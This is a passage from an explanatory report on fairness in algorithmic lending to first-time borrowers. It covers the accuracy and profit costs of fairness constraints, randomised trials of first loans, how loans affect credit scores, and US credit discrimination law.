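The researchers roughly estimate that losing a formal job accounts for about 14% of all defaults on the card. Some causes of the other 86%, such as illness, are also hard to foresee, but others may not be, so the estimate doesn't show that new borrowers default because of bad luck that no model could foresee. The effect of losing an informal job is unknown because the records miss informal work. In the early draft, the researchers could find only 18% of the cardholders in the social security data.

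A lender may also be able to predict who would be hurt by a shock even if it can't predict the shock. Castellanos and colleagues found that losing 1,000 pesos of cash over 18 months raised default by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, whether the cause was a lost job, a higher interest rate or a higher minimum payment. Of two applicants who are equally likely to lose their jobs, the one with no savings is much more likely to miss payments afterwards than the one with three months of wages saved. Bank statements, unlike credit files, show this difference. So cash-flow data are worth collecting even where defaults begin with bad luck, and a lender that finds many applicants without savings could offer them instalments that pause after a job loss.

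## What inclusion costs in accuracy and profit

Even with useful data, a lender that approves only applicants above its break-even point will turn away many first-time borrowers who would repay. Approving more of them usually reduces accuracy or profit. Researchers disagree about how much, partly because some measure accuracy on past loans, some measure accuracy among all applicants, and others measure profit.

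### Why a limit looks costly on past loans

Training searches a set of possible models, M, for the one with the lowest loss on past loans. A limit on differences between groups removes some of those models and leaves a smaller set, C. The best model in C was already available in M, so

lowest L in C ≥ lowest L in M.

The limit therefore leaves L unchanged if the best model already meets it, and raises L otherwise. This holds for any limit, but only for the loss on the data used to fit the model. If past loans misrepresent the people who apply, the model with the lowest L may perform poorly on applicants, and a limit that rules it out can help.

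In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested how fairness methods affect accuracy outside lending, using data on 856 school pupils. They trained models on people's guesses about how the pupils would do, which were probably biased. Fairness methods made the models' predictions less accurate when compared with those guesses, but more accurate when compared with the pupils' actual results.

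### When the records are missing people who repaid

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out when a fairness constraint can undo the effect of biased records. Suppose a lender has 600 applicants with credit files, half of whom have a clean record, and 400 first-time applicants, half of whom have steady bank deposits. In each group, 90% of that half would repay, compared with 10% of the other half. The lender's records include every first-time borrower who defaulted but only a tenth of those who repaid.

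| Rule for first-time applicants | Wrong decisions according to the records | Wrong decisions in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 20 | 200 |
| Approve people with steady deposits | 22 | 40 |

A model trained only for accuracy will reject every first-time applicant, because the records show 20 defaulters and only 18 repayers among those with steady deposits. An equal opportunity limit prevents this. The lender approves 90% of repayers with credit files, so it could reject all first-time applicants only by also rejecting everyone with a file, which would add 240 mistakes to avoid 2. The best model that meets the limit approves first-time applicants with steady deposits. It makes two more mistakes than the accuracy-only model according to the records, but 160 fewer in reality. The lender also earns 10 on each of the 180 repayers and loses 40 on each of the 20 defaulters, for a profit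 of 1,000.

Blum and Stangl proved that this works under two conditions. When only repayers are missing, the one that matters here is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0,

where r is the disadvantaged group's share of applicants, η is the error rate of the best possible rule and β is the share of the group's repayers who remain in the records. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (0.09 − 0.1), or 0.476. The first term is large because most applicants have files and their records are reliable. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extended the result to cases where the best rule makes more mistakes about some people than about others.

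Demographic parity works less well in Blum and Stangl's analysis because they check it on the biased records. In the example, people with steady deposits are only 17% of recorded first-time borrowers, so matching the 50% approval rate of people with credit files would force the lender to approve many others who would default. But a lender usually keeps the application forms of people it rejected. If it checks parity across all its applicants, the correct rule approves 50% of each group and satisfies parity.

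The theory fits real first-time borrowers poorly in two ways. It assumes that both groups repay at the same rate, but the invented lender's first-time applicants repay less often than the others in most versions of the example. It also assumes that the missing repayers are a random selection of all repayers. If the lender had lent only to first-time applicants with steady deposits, every first-time repayer in its records would have steady deposits. The correct rule would then appear to approve 100% of first-time repayers, against 90% of repayers with credit files. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender would have to approve fewer first-time applicants or more people with credit files, although the rule was already fair.

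Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, reach a similar general conclusion. Whether a limit helps depends on the kind of bias in the data, and minimising a measure of unfairness doesn't always give the fairest result. Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, deliberately biased the training data, including a set of German credit records, but not the test data. Many standard fairness methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, although reweighting and one other simple method held up. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the correct data often beat most of the fairness methods. This is a reason for lenders to spend money on collecting outcomes before relying on a limit to make up for missing ones.

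### Separate cut-offs for lower-income areas

*One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives the most detailed estimate of what inclusion would cost lenders. The researchers used credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021 for a sample of Americans to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. They compared logistic regression with XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence. They trained each model on two years of data and tested it on a later period.

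They then compared people in neighbourhoods whose typical income was below 80% of the surrounding area's with everyone else. With a single cut-off, the XGBoost score approved 91% of people in better-off areas who would repay, but 85% of such people in lower-income areas. To close the gap, the researchers lowered the cut-off only for lower-income areas.

Meursault, Moulton and colleagues measured profit as the number of approved people who repaid minus four times the number who defaulted, the same ratio as the invented lender's gain of 10 and loss of 40. They indexed it so that the highest profit in the study was 1,000. Closing the gap reduced this index by about 0.6%. A lender that switched from logistic regression with one cut-off to XGBoost with two would still raise its index from just under 990 to just under 995. The journal version, *One threshold doesn't fit all* (2025), concludes that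 the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost of separate cut-offs. But a lender could get those gains without separate cut-offs, and one that already uses machine learning has no new gain to offset the cost.

The cost is small partly because loans to people just below a profit-maximising cut-off nearly break even. Suppose the invented lender has ten first-time applicants at each percentage point of repayment probability below 80%. It loses 0.50 on average on a loan to someone at 79% and 2.50 on a loan to someone at 75%. Lowering the cut-off to 75% adds 50 loans, of which 38 or 39 would be repaid, and costs 75. Lowering it to 70% adds 100 loans and costs 275. Because doubling the number of extra loans almost quadruples the cost, a lender can narrow a gap for much less than it would cost to close it.

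The benefits are harder to state precisely. In lower-income areas, Meursault and colleagues report that approved borrowers who repay rose from 58.6% to 68.2% of the population, and approved borrowers who default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. These shares don't fit the rest of the results. The 9.6-point increase is larger than the six- or seven-point gap that the new cut-offs were supposed to close. If it takes four repaid loans to cover each default, the change would also raise profit (9.6 − 4 × 1.8 = 2.4 per 100 people) instead of lowering it. The study shows that separate cut-offs reach more people who would repay and more who would default, but it doesn't reliably show how many of each.

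The study provides little evidence about first-time borrowers, because everyone in the sample had a credit file and the researchers dropped people whose files appeared only intermittently. They also assumed that people would repay a new loan as they repaid their existing debts, but first-time borrowers have no existing debts.

### A lender in Southern Europe

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, a July 2026 preprint, examines 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. It compares a disadvantaged group, identified from surnames and postcodes, with other applicants. The approval ratio is the group's approval rate divided by the other applicants' rate, so 1 means equal rates.

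| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression with reweighting | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Decision trees trained to hide group membership | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Here the more accurate model treated the group worse, and reweighting raised the ratio substantially while lowering AUC by 1.1 points. This reweighting balances groups and outcomes in the training data, unlike the reweighting used for reject inference. The preprint concludes that fairness and accuracy conflict less than people assume.

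The preprint's treatment of rejected applicants undermines that conclusion. It defines default as failing to repay within 12 months of the loan, and gives all 20,000 applications an outcome. But a rejected application has no loan to repay, and the preprint never discusses rejected applicants or reject inference. If the data include only loans the lender made, the approval ratio describes which existing borrowers the model would accept again and leaves out everyone the lender turned away.

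Some of the figures also contradict each other. The group's approval rate is 5.7 percentage points lower than the others', and a ratio of 0.67 then implies approval rates of only about 12% and 17%. But about 85% of the people in the data repaid, so a model that approved so few could be right at most about a third of the time, and the preprint reports 78.5%. The model's average squared prediction error, 0.162, is also worse than the 0.129 a lender would get by predicting a 15.2% chance of default for everybody. The exact ratios and the reported losses from raising them therefore deserve little weight.

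Greater accuracy does not always widen the gap between groups. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) cites a study by Bono and colleagues, who found that machine learning improved accuracy on a large UK credit data set without systematically worsening fairness across groups.

### The same fall in AUC can cost nothing or a third of profit

A lender can't work out how much money it would lose by knowing only that AUC would fall by 1.1 points. AUC counts every pair of a repayer and a defaulter equally, while profit depends on which applicants fall on each side of the cut-off. Suppose a model sorts the invented lender's 400 first-time applicants into four groups of 100, with repayment rates of 92%, 86%, 64% and 44%. The lender approves the two safest groups and earns 600 + 300 = 900. The table shows the effects of three ways the model could get worse.

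| Change to the model | AUC | Approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 200 | 900 |
| It can't tell the two riskiest groups apart | 0.724 | 200 | 900 |
| It can't tell the two middle groups apart | 0.721 | 100 | 600 |
| It scores everyone 7 points too low | 0.755 | 100 | 600 |

Confusing the two riskiest groups lowers AUC but doesn't reduce profit, because the lender rejects both anyway. Confusing the middle groups lowers AUC by almost the same amount but cuts profit by a third, because the combined group has a repayment rate of 75% and the lender now rejects all of it. Scoring everybody too low also cuts profit by a third, but it doesn't change AUC because the ranking stays the same.

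*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) found similar mismatches when it tested eight fairness methods on seven credit data sets. It compared applicants under 25 with everyone else, which is useful here because young people often have short credit histories. The table gives the average change relative to a model with no fairness method.

| Method | AUC | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for predictions that reveal the group | +0.4% | −4.3% |
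| Reweighting the training data | −3.2% | −23% |
| Rescaling scores separately for each group | −0.5% | −27% |
| Changing decisions for uncertain cases | −8.6% | −31% |

Reweighting was one of the most effective methods at narrowing the gap in error rates between the groups, but it reduced profit far more than its effect on AUC would suggest. Across all the methods, bringing the gap below 0.2 reduced profit by about 4.9%, while removing it entirely reduced profit by more than 35%.

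The 4.9% is probably too low for a lender starting from scratch. The study tried many combinations of methods and models and picked the best by their results on the test data, but a lender has to choose before it sees the results. The cost also depends on prices. The study assumed that an average default loses about as much as a repaid loan earns, whereas the invented lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

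A lender can train its model to account for the money each loan gains or loses. *Yielding Fairness* (Tavory, Bar and colleagues, 2026) weights each past case by that amount, so a repaid loan that earned 10 gets a weight of 10, and a default that lost 40 gets a weight of 40. The shopkeeper from the earlier example, who stopped paying when only 5 was left, counts as a default with a weight of 5. On nine of ten public data sets, this method ranked cases by value better than ordinary training did. The weighting makes no difference if every repaid loan earns the same amount and every default loses the same amount. When the amounts vary, it can work against inclusion, because if two people pose a similar risk of loss, the method first rejects the one who brings in less revenue, who may well be a first-time borrower.

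The cost can also depend on which fairness objective the lender chooses. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) found in a simulation that demographic parity generally cost more than equal opportunity. But the simulated lender charged 10% and lost 70% of the loan on each default, so it needed 87.5% of its borrowers to repay to break even. Every model lost money, and the lender would have done best by not lending at all, which makes the size of the differences hard to interpret.

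### Who pays

The invented lender can pay for inclusion out of the 2,350 profit on its existing loans. Lowering the first-time cut-off to 75% would cost it 75, or about 3% of that profit. A lender with thinner margins might be unable or unwilling to do this.

The new borrowers can pay the cost of inclusion through higher interest. At a 75% chance of repayment, the lender breaks even if it earns 13.30 instead of 10 on each repaid loan.

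The lender can also spread the cost of inclusion over its other customers. A cost of 75 comes to only 0.17 for each of the 439 existing borrowers who repay. Such cross-subsidies can exist unplanned. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), for example, examined a US online lender whose pricing appeared to favour Black borrowers and men when loan returns were compared. But a rival with no first-time borrowers could undercut the lender and take its safest customers, so the subsidy is more stable if every lender has to take part. Cohen and colleagues (2025), cited by Fang and colleagues, show that a fixed fairness rule can have unintended effects on groups over time, as lending policies change who applies.

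A government can pay for inclusion by guaranteeing part of the loss on each default. Suppose a public fund covers half of the hypothetical lender's losses. The lender then loses 20 on a default instead of 40, so its break-even repayment rate falls from 80% to 67%. If 70% of the 360 rejected first-time applicants would repay, the lender can approve them all and earn 252 × 10 − 108 × 20 = 360. The fund pays 2,160, or about 8.60 for each of these borrowers who repays.

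If 85% of the 360 would repay, the lender could have lent to them profitably without help, and the fund would spend 1,080 on loans that needed no subsidy. Neither the lender nor the fund knows the repayment rate beforehand, but they will learn it from the guaranteed loans. A guarantee therefore also pays for exploration, and the fund can reduce its cover once the lender knows the rate.

The Kosovo Credit Guarantee Fund (KCGF) shares the risk on loans to small firms that lack collateral or a credit history. According to its *Impact Report* (2026), which covers ten years, the fund has supported more than €1 billion of lending, and first-time borrowers were a significant share of the firms. This is good evidence that banks will use a guarantee on a large scale, but the total includes any loans they would have made without one.

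An evaluation summarised by What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, found that firms with a partial guarantee paid lower interest and had more long-term debt, but their total bank debt didn't change. They were also more likely to default one or two years later, though not after three. The scheme wasn't specific to new borrowers, but the result suggests that a guarantee can improve the terms of existing lending without increasing the amount lent.

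Colombia's CREO programme for first-time borrowers combines partial guarantees with a bonus that also rewards repayment. Under *Resolución Número 06* (2024), issued by the Colombian development finance body Finagro, borrowers get back up to 5% of the loan after repaying at least 70% of the principal, if they pay as agreed and never fall more than 30 days behind. Like the promise of a larger second loan, the bonus makes a good record a weaker guide to later repayment.

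## Whether a first loan helps the borrower

Paying to include more borrowers makes sense only if approval leaves them better off. Three randomised trials have tested this by giving some applicants easier access to a loan than others. Two found benefits within a year, and the third found that a loan raised some people's credit scores and lowered others'.

### Instant loans in Nigeria

The Nigerian phone lender discussed earlier charges 15% to 22% a month. Björkegren and colleagues enrolled 46,937 of its new applicants in a trial. The lender approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its usual cut-off to the other half. It also randomly set the maximum first loan for each approved applicant, from about $3 to $35. The researchers surveyed 1,618 people about three months later.

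The evidence comes mainly from the minority of applicants who scored below the cut-off, since the lender would have approved the rest anyway. Automatic approval raised their borrowing from the lender by $30 on average, some of which replaced money from friends and family. It also raised their well-being by 0.28 standard deviations on an index of depression and life satisfaction, mostly because they had fewer symptoms of depression. Larger loan offers made no clear difference.

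This gain is nearly three times the average effect on mental health that a review found for cash transfers, even though the transfers were about eleven times as big as the loans and didn't have to be repaid. The researchers suggest that a small loan can help a lot if it arrives when someone needs it, for example to pay rent or a medical bill.

The true effect may well be smaller than estimated. The 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.49 standard deviations. Automatic approval led only 37 more people in every 100 to take out a loan, so if all the benefit came from borrowing, each extra borrower gained about 0.76 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Borrowers had also not yet repaid 46% of the credit they had received, so many still owed money when they were surveyed.

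The two groups may not have been fully comparable either. The researchers dropped people who had never received a credit score, usually because they hadn't opened the app. That removed 31% of those surveyed in the automatic-approval group but only 13% in the other. An engineering error that delayed some assignments to the second group may explain part of the difference. The remaining people were similar on nearly all measured characteristics.

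Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the loans had no large effect, good or bad, on income or spending. But the 95% interval for spending runs from a fall of nearly 40% to a rise of about 65%, and the survey recorded income only in five broad bands. A $30 loan was unlikely to have an effect big enough for this survey to detect.

A three-month survey also can't show what happens to people who keep borrowing. The researchers cite a study of digital loans in Kenya, whose customers had held accounts for at least 18 months. People who scored just above the lender's cut-off were about 6 percentage points less likely to cut back on expenses after a shock than people just below it. This suggests that some benefits last, though the Nigerian trial found no such effect.

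### Rejected applicants in South Africa

Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, studied larger loans over a longer period. They worked with a South African lender that offered new customers four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted rejected applicants into clearly bad risks and marginal ones. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the 787 marginal applicants for the officers to approve. The officers, whose pay depended partly on repayment, approved only 172 of the 325.

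Interviewers who knew nothing about the experiment surveyed 626 of the households six to twelve months after the application, when the original loans had fallen due. The study compares everyone the computer chose with everyone it didn't, so the officers' choices don't distort the comparison.

| Outcome | Effect of being chosen for approval |
|---|---|
| Applicant in work | 11 percentage points higher |
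| Household went hungry in the past month | 5.8 points lower |
| Household above the poverty line | 7.4 points higher |
| Index of mental health | 0.15 standard deviations worse |
| Index of all outcomes | 0.07 standard deviations better |

Only about half of those chosen got a loan, so the gain in employment for those who did would be roughly twice as large, or about 22 points from a typical loan of $127. Karlan and Zinman think the loans helped people keep their jobs, for example by paying for car repairs or other transport. Everyone in the trial had a confirmed job at the start, so a gain that large should also mean fewer people leaving one. But people chosen for approval were only 2.8 points less likely to say they had left a job. The margins of error for the two figures overlap, so the true effect on employment could be well below 11 points.

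The worse mental health score came mainly from stress. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, men had fewer symptoms of depression even though stress rose.

The trial also provides evidence about debt traps, in which people borrow repeatedly to repay earlier loans and eventually default. Karlan and Zinman checked credit records about one and two years after the application. People chosen for approval were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to have a credit score than those not chosen, and among people with a score, the two groups' averages were no different. A widespread debt trap would probably have lowered scores by then. But about nine in ten people in the sample had a score at each check, so probably few were first-time borrowers.

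The lender also made about $32 on each marginal loan, although borrowers repaid only 71.5% of these loans in full, compared with 76.4% of its ordinary loans to new customers. The loans were still profitable because the lender charged a high price. A borrower who took 1,000 rand paid back 1,470, so the lender gained 470 on a repaid loan and lost at most 1,000 on a default. It therefore needed borrowers to repay at most 68% of the loans (1,000 / 1,470) to break even.

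These results are encouraging for inclusion, but they come from applicants whom loan officers had already judged nearly good enough. The officers had ruled out another 705 people, and the trial provides no evidence about how a loan would have affected them.

### Loans meant to build a credit record

If the main benefit of a first loan is a credit record, a lender could offer a loan designed only for that. Zinman and colleagues tested one at a credit union in St. Louis. The credit union put $600 into a locked account. The customer made twelve monthly payments of about $54, and the credit union released $50 after each one. The loan cost about $4 a month and required very little spare cash.

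The researchers recruited more than 1,500 members who wanted to improve their credit. They told a random half to complete an online course of about an hour before taking out the loan. Only six people started the course, and staff didn't enforce the requirement, but it put many people off. Within 18 months, 12% of that group had taken out the loan, compared with 30% of the others.

Easier access to the loan had no effect on the average credit score, because gains for some people cancelled out losses for others. After six months, scores had risen by about 15 points among the third of people with the least activity on instalment loans and fallen by about 17 points among the third with the most. The most active third also fell behind more often, mostly on debts they already had. After 12 months, there was weaker evidence that the effects differed between people.

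The gain of 15 points may not apply to first-time borrowers, even though they have no existing instalment loans, because the researchers could measure a change in score only for people who already had a score. Nearly a fifth of the sample had no score at the start, and the loan didn't make people more likely to get one.

In the trial, the scores of people who took the loan improved by 11 points more than those of people who had the same easy access but didn't take it. Since the loan had no average effect, this difference must reflect who chose to take it. A lender that reported only its customers' progress would be taking credit for improvements they would have made anyway.

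### What default does to a new record

About 40% of the people who took the St. Louis loan were more than 30 days late at least once. In the United States, a payment that late stays on a credit report for seven years, so missing one $54 payment can affect a person's credit long after a twelve-month loan ends.

Default is common among new borrowers. In Nigeria, 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once within about three months. In South Africa, borrowers did not fully repay 28.5% of the marginal loans. In Mexico, 36% of the newest holders of the card discussed earlier defaulted within 26 months.

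The consequences of default depend on the lender. The Nigerian company charged no late fee but refused to lend again to people who defaulted. The South African company reported defaults to credit bureaus and could call borrowers repeatedly, take them to court or have money deducted from their wages.

A default can do particular damage to first-time borrowers because they have little else in their credit file to offset it. Someone who has held ten accounts for ten years has about 1,200 monthly payments on file, while someone six months into a first loan has six. Payment history is also the largest part of a FICO score. Before the loan, a first-time borrower could have asked a lender to look at bank statements instead of a credit file, but after a default, any lender that checks the file will see it.

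### When a loan raises a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of this risk. They assumed that repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points, that defaulting lowers it by 150, and that a rejected applicant's score stays the same. If the borrower's chance of repayment is p, the expected change from getting a loan is

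75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) = 225 × p − 150.

The expected change in score is positive only when p is above 150/225, or two thirds. The invented lender's cut-off is 80%, so everyone it approves can expect their score to rise. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, a lender that maximises profit won't lower a group's average score if its break-even repayment rate is higher than the rate above which borrowers' scores are expected to rise.

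But such a lender also rejects people who would gain, such as an applicant with a 75% chance of repayment, who can expect a loan to raise their score by about 19 points. On this measure, an inclusion goal does the most good for applicants between 67% and 80%, since the lender rejects them and a loan would probably improve their record. Below 67%, a loan lowers the expected score, even for applicants above 50%, who are more likely to repay than to default.

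The figures of 75 and 150 are assumptions, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If repaying added only 37.5 points, the threshold would be 80%, which is also the lender's cut-off, so lending to anyone below it would hurt both sides. If repaying added 150 points, the threshold would be 50%. The South African results are consistent with the original figures. At a repayment rate of 71.5%, those figures imply an average rise of only about 11 points per borrower, or 5 to 6 points across everyone the computer chose, which would be hard to distinguish from no change.

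First-time borrowers have no credit score to add 75 points to. Repaying might give them their first score, which could help them more than a 75-point gain would help someone who already has one. A credit score also leaves out benefits such as keeping a job, so a loan could help someone even if it lowered their expected score.

### When equal approval rates hurt the group

Approving more members of a group raises its average score only while more than two thirds of the additional people would repay. A lender that must approve two groups at equal rates can push one of them past this point. Suppose the invented lender's 400 first-time applicants are riskier than those in the earlier examples and fall into four bands of 100, with repayment chances of 90%, 75%, 55% and 30%.

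| First-time applicants approved | Lender's profit | Total change in their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Safest 100 | 500 | +5,250 |
| Safest 200 | 250 | +7,125 |
| Safest 300 | −1,000 | +4,500 |
| All 400 | −3,500 | −3,750 |

A lender interested only in profit approves the safest 100 of the 400 first-time applicants. It approves 75% of applicants with credit files, so demographic parity requires it to approve 300 first-time applicants. This costs the lender 1,500 and raises the applicants' total score by less than the profit-only rule does, so parity leaves first-time borrowers worse off on this measure. If the lender approved everyone with a file, parity would require it to approve all 400 first-time applicants, and their average score would fall.

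Parity has a better effect when more of the group would repay. In the earlier example with 286 repayers among the 400 applicants, the lender met both parity and equal opportunity by approving 300 people, 78% of whom repaid. Their scores would rise by 25.5 points on average. Approving all 400 would raise the average score by about 11 points. At Monedo, 66% of the loans granted without scoring went bad, and under the same assumptions approving everyone would lower the average score by about 74 points.

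Whether equal approval rates help first-time borrowers depends on how many of the rejected applicants would repay, which the lender doesn't know. If 70% of the 360 rejected applicants would repay, approving them all raises their scores by 7.5 points on average. If only 60% would, their scores fall by 15 points on average.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. If a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity did not, and had a similar effect to seeking profit alone. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered the average. The bank then needed 91% of borrowers to repay, so it approved fewer white applicants, and matching their approval rate meant approving fewer Black applicants too.

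Equal opportunity isn't always safer, though. The researchers show that it can lead a lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than the lender would if it simply sought profit, and that in some populations it harms that group while equal approval rates would help. They also show that both rules are more likely to help if the lender underestimates a group's scores, as can easily happen with first-time borrowers.

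One proposed alternative avoids comparing groups. The lender decides how much profit it is willing to give up, then chooses the cut-off that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most within that budget. With a budget slightly above 250, the lender in the table would approve the safest 200, which gives the largest gain. This is a version of the combined objective of profit and benefit, with the credit score used as a proxy for the borrower's welfare. It depends on good predictions of how loans change scores, which a lender with few first-time borrowers won't have.

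### When the lender gains from a better record

So far, the model has treated lending below the break-even point as a cost to the lender. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that a borrower who repays becomes a better customer, which can make such a loan worthwhile.

Suppose an applicant has a 79% chance of repaying, and that repaying one loan raises their chance of repaying the next to 85%. The invented lender loses 0.50 on average on the first loan. It lends again only if the borrower repays, and makes 2.50 on average on the second loan. Its expected profit over both loans is 0.79 × 2.50 − 0.50, or about 1.50. Under this assumption, the lender could lower its cut-off to about 77% without losing money over the two loans. The gain comes from a change in the borrower, so it would exist even if the lender already knew everyone's chance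 of repaying and didn't need test loans.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the idea on the same credit score data. Their lender gave a weight between 0 and 1 to lowering the rejection rate of the group it rejected most, and the remaining weight to reducing its own losses. With Liu's figures of 75 and 150, for every weight below 0.19 there was a higher weight that, once scores had changed, was better for the lender or the borrowers and worse for neither. At a weight of 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from a score of about 655 to 580, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. When a repaid loan raised the borrower's score by more, it was worth giving fairness more weight.

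The result depends on how the lender pursues fairness. When the lender aimed to equalise rejection rates, it also turned away more white applicants, who were 88% of the population, and its losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

This argument supports lending a little below the break-even point, but probably not as far below as the drop from 655 to 580 suggests. The researchers compare the lender's losses only after scores have changed, so they leave out losses on the first round of loans, which grow quickly as the cut-off falls. The argument also depends on the borrower coming back to the same lender instead of moving to a cheaper competitor.

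A lender that judges its model by accuracy could mistake harm it has done to its borrowers for an improvement in the model. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repaying never raises a score and defaulting lowers it by 150 points. Approving more Black applicants then made the group less creditworthy, and the model's accuracy improved although the lender's profit did not. Rejecting someone who would have repaid counts as an error, and after the defaults fewer of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

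## Whether the law allows lenders to use or target groups

A lender that wants to close an approval gap, correct its model for one group or run a programme for people it usually rejects has to know who belongs to the group and act on that knowledge. The law often forbids this when race or sex defines the group. First-time borrowers are not a protected group in the United States, the European Union or India, so lenders have much more freedom to treat them as a separate category. Legal problems arise when a lender uses a protected trait to reach them, or when a rule about credit history excludes one race or sex more than another.

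### An audit of 79,251 loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform funded in 2019. The platform's software approved and priced loans without human involvement and did not use race or gender. The researchers applied economist Gary Becker's test. If a lender prices risk correctly, its loans to every group should earn about the same return, so a group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk.

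The annualised internal rate of return on a loan is the yearly interest rate at which the borrower's repayments are worth exactly the amount lent. It was 7.7% for loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform therefore seems to have undercharged Black borrowers and men for their risk, and overcharged women.

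The researchers checked two other explanations for the gaps. A cautious lender may want a higher return on riskier loans, as this platform did. But the platform earned less from Black borrowers and men even though its target returns for them were among the highest it set. Some borrowers may also be better at shopping around and accept only cheap offers, but the gaps remained when the researchers estimated what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for.

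That left errors in the model. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same facts about each borrower. Their model predicted too few defaults among Black borrowers and slightly too many among women. The platform's prices fit this pattern, since Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate, and women defaulted less often than men.

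### A correction that US law forbids

A model that ignores group membership can mispredict a group's default rate even if it makes the best possible use of all other data. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have identical records, but 800 belong to one group and default at 10%, while 200 belong to another and default at 15%. Without group membership, the best prediction for every borrower is the average, 11%, which is one point too high for the larger group and four points too low for the smaller one. A model that uses group membership would predict 10% and 15%. Something missing from the records must cause the difference, and the researchers suggest that groups may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends in a bad month.

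When the researchers added race and gender to their model, its predictions matched actual default rates in every group, so a lender using it would treat equal risks equally. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, but many decisions would have changed. Approvals would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.5 points for men, and risen by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would have risen by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men.

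The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars US lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. Basing a decision on one of these traits is disparate treatment, even if it makes the prediction more accurate. Separate models for men and women, which Mexican law allows, are therefore illegal in the United States. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use it as long as it does not count against elderly applicants. A model may legally lower a 22-year-old's score for being young, and many first-time borrowers are young.

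The same correction is legal for first-time borrowers, because a lack of credit history is not a protected characteristic. A lender can use whether an applicant has borrowed before as a model input, train a separate model for first-time borrowers or give their loans more weight. But 40 past loans are too few to measure how far off the predictions are.

### What funded loans leave out

A comparison of returns covers only people who got a loan. The researchers point out that a lender could therefore refuse minority applicants at random, offer fair terms to the rest and pass the test. The invented lender earns an average of 5.00 on each loan to a borrower with a credit file and 2.50 on each loan to a first-time borrower. Judged by profit per loan, it appears to favour first-time borrowers, although it has turned away 360 of 400. Test loans would lower the first-time average further and make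 the lender look more generous.

Like most US lenders outside mortgages, the platform also had to estimate its customers' race and gender, and it used their surnames, addresses and first names to do so. The researchers cite evidence that such estimates can substantially understate racial gaps, so the true differences in return may be larger.

### The end of the effects test

When the audit came out, its findings left the platform with two legal risks. Prices that differed by group for reasons other than credit risk could count as disparate impact, and the most direct way to fix them was disparate treatment. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, removed the first risk by deleting disparate impact from Regulation B, the rules that implement ECOA.

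Regulation B had called this the "effects test" since 1977. Under the test, a challenger first had to show that a neutral practice disproportionately hurt a protected group. The lender then had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need. Even then, the practice could be illegal if the lender could meet the need about as well in a less harmful way.

The invented lender shows how much depended on the last step. Suppose again that 500 of its applicants belong to an ethnic minority and 500 do not, and that 220 of the minority applicants and 180 of the others are first-time applicants. Its model approves everyone with a credit file and rejects all first-time applicants. It therefore approves 56% of minority applicants and 64% of the others, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in a hundred. The lender could reply that it needs to predict repayment. But a challenger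 could have pointed to the alternative model from the earlier example, which approves every first-time applicant and is at least as accurate on the known outcomes.

The lender would have had a good answer, because the alternative would lend to 360 people whom nobody has tested. Selective labels would therefore have made the case hard for both sides to prove. Since July, a challenger cannot bring it under Regulation B without showing that the lender meant to discriminate. This also weakens some researchers' 2025 view that US law requires lenders to search for less discriminatory models, because the effects test was the main federal basis for that duty outside housing.

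### The bureau's reasons and the critics' replies

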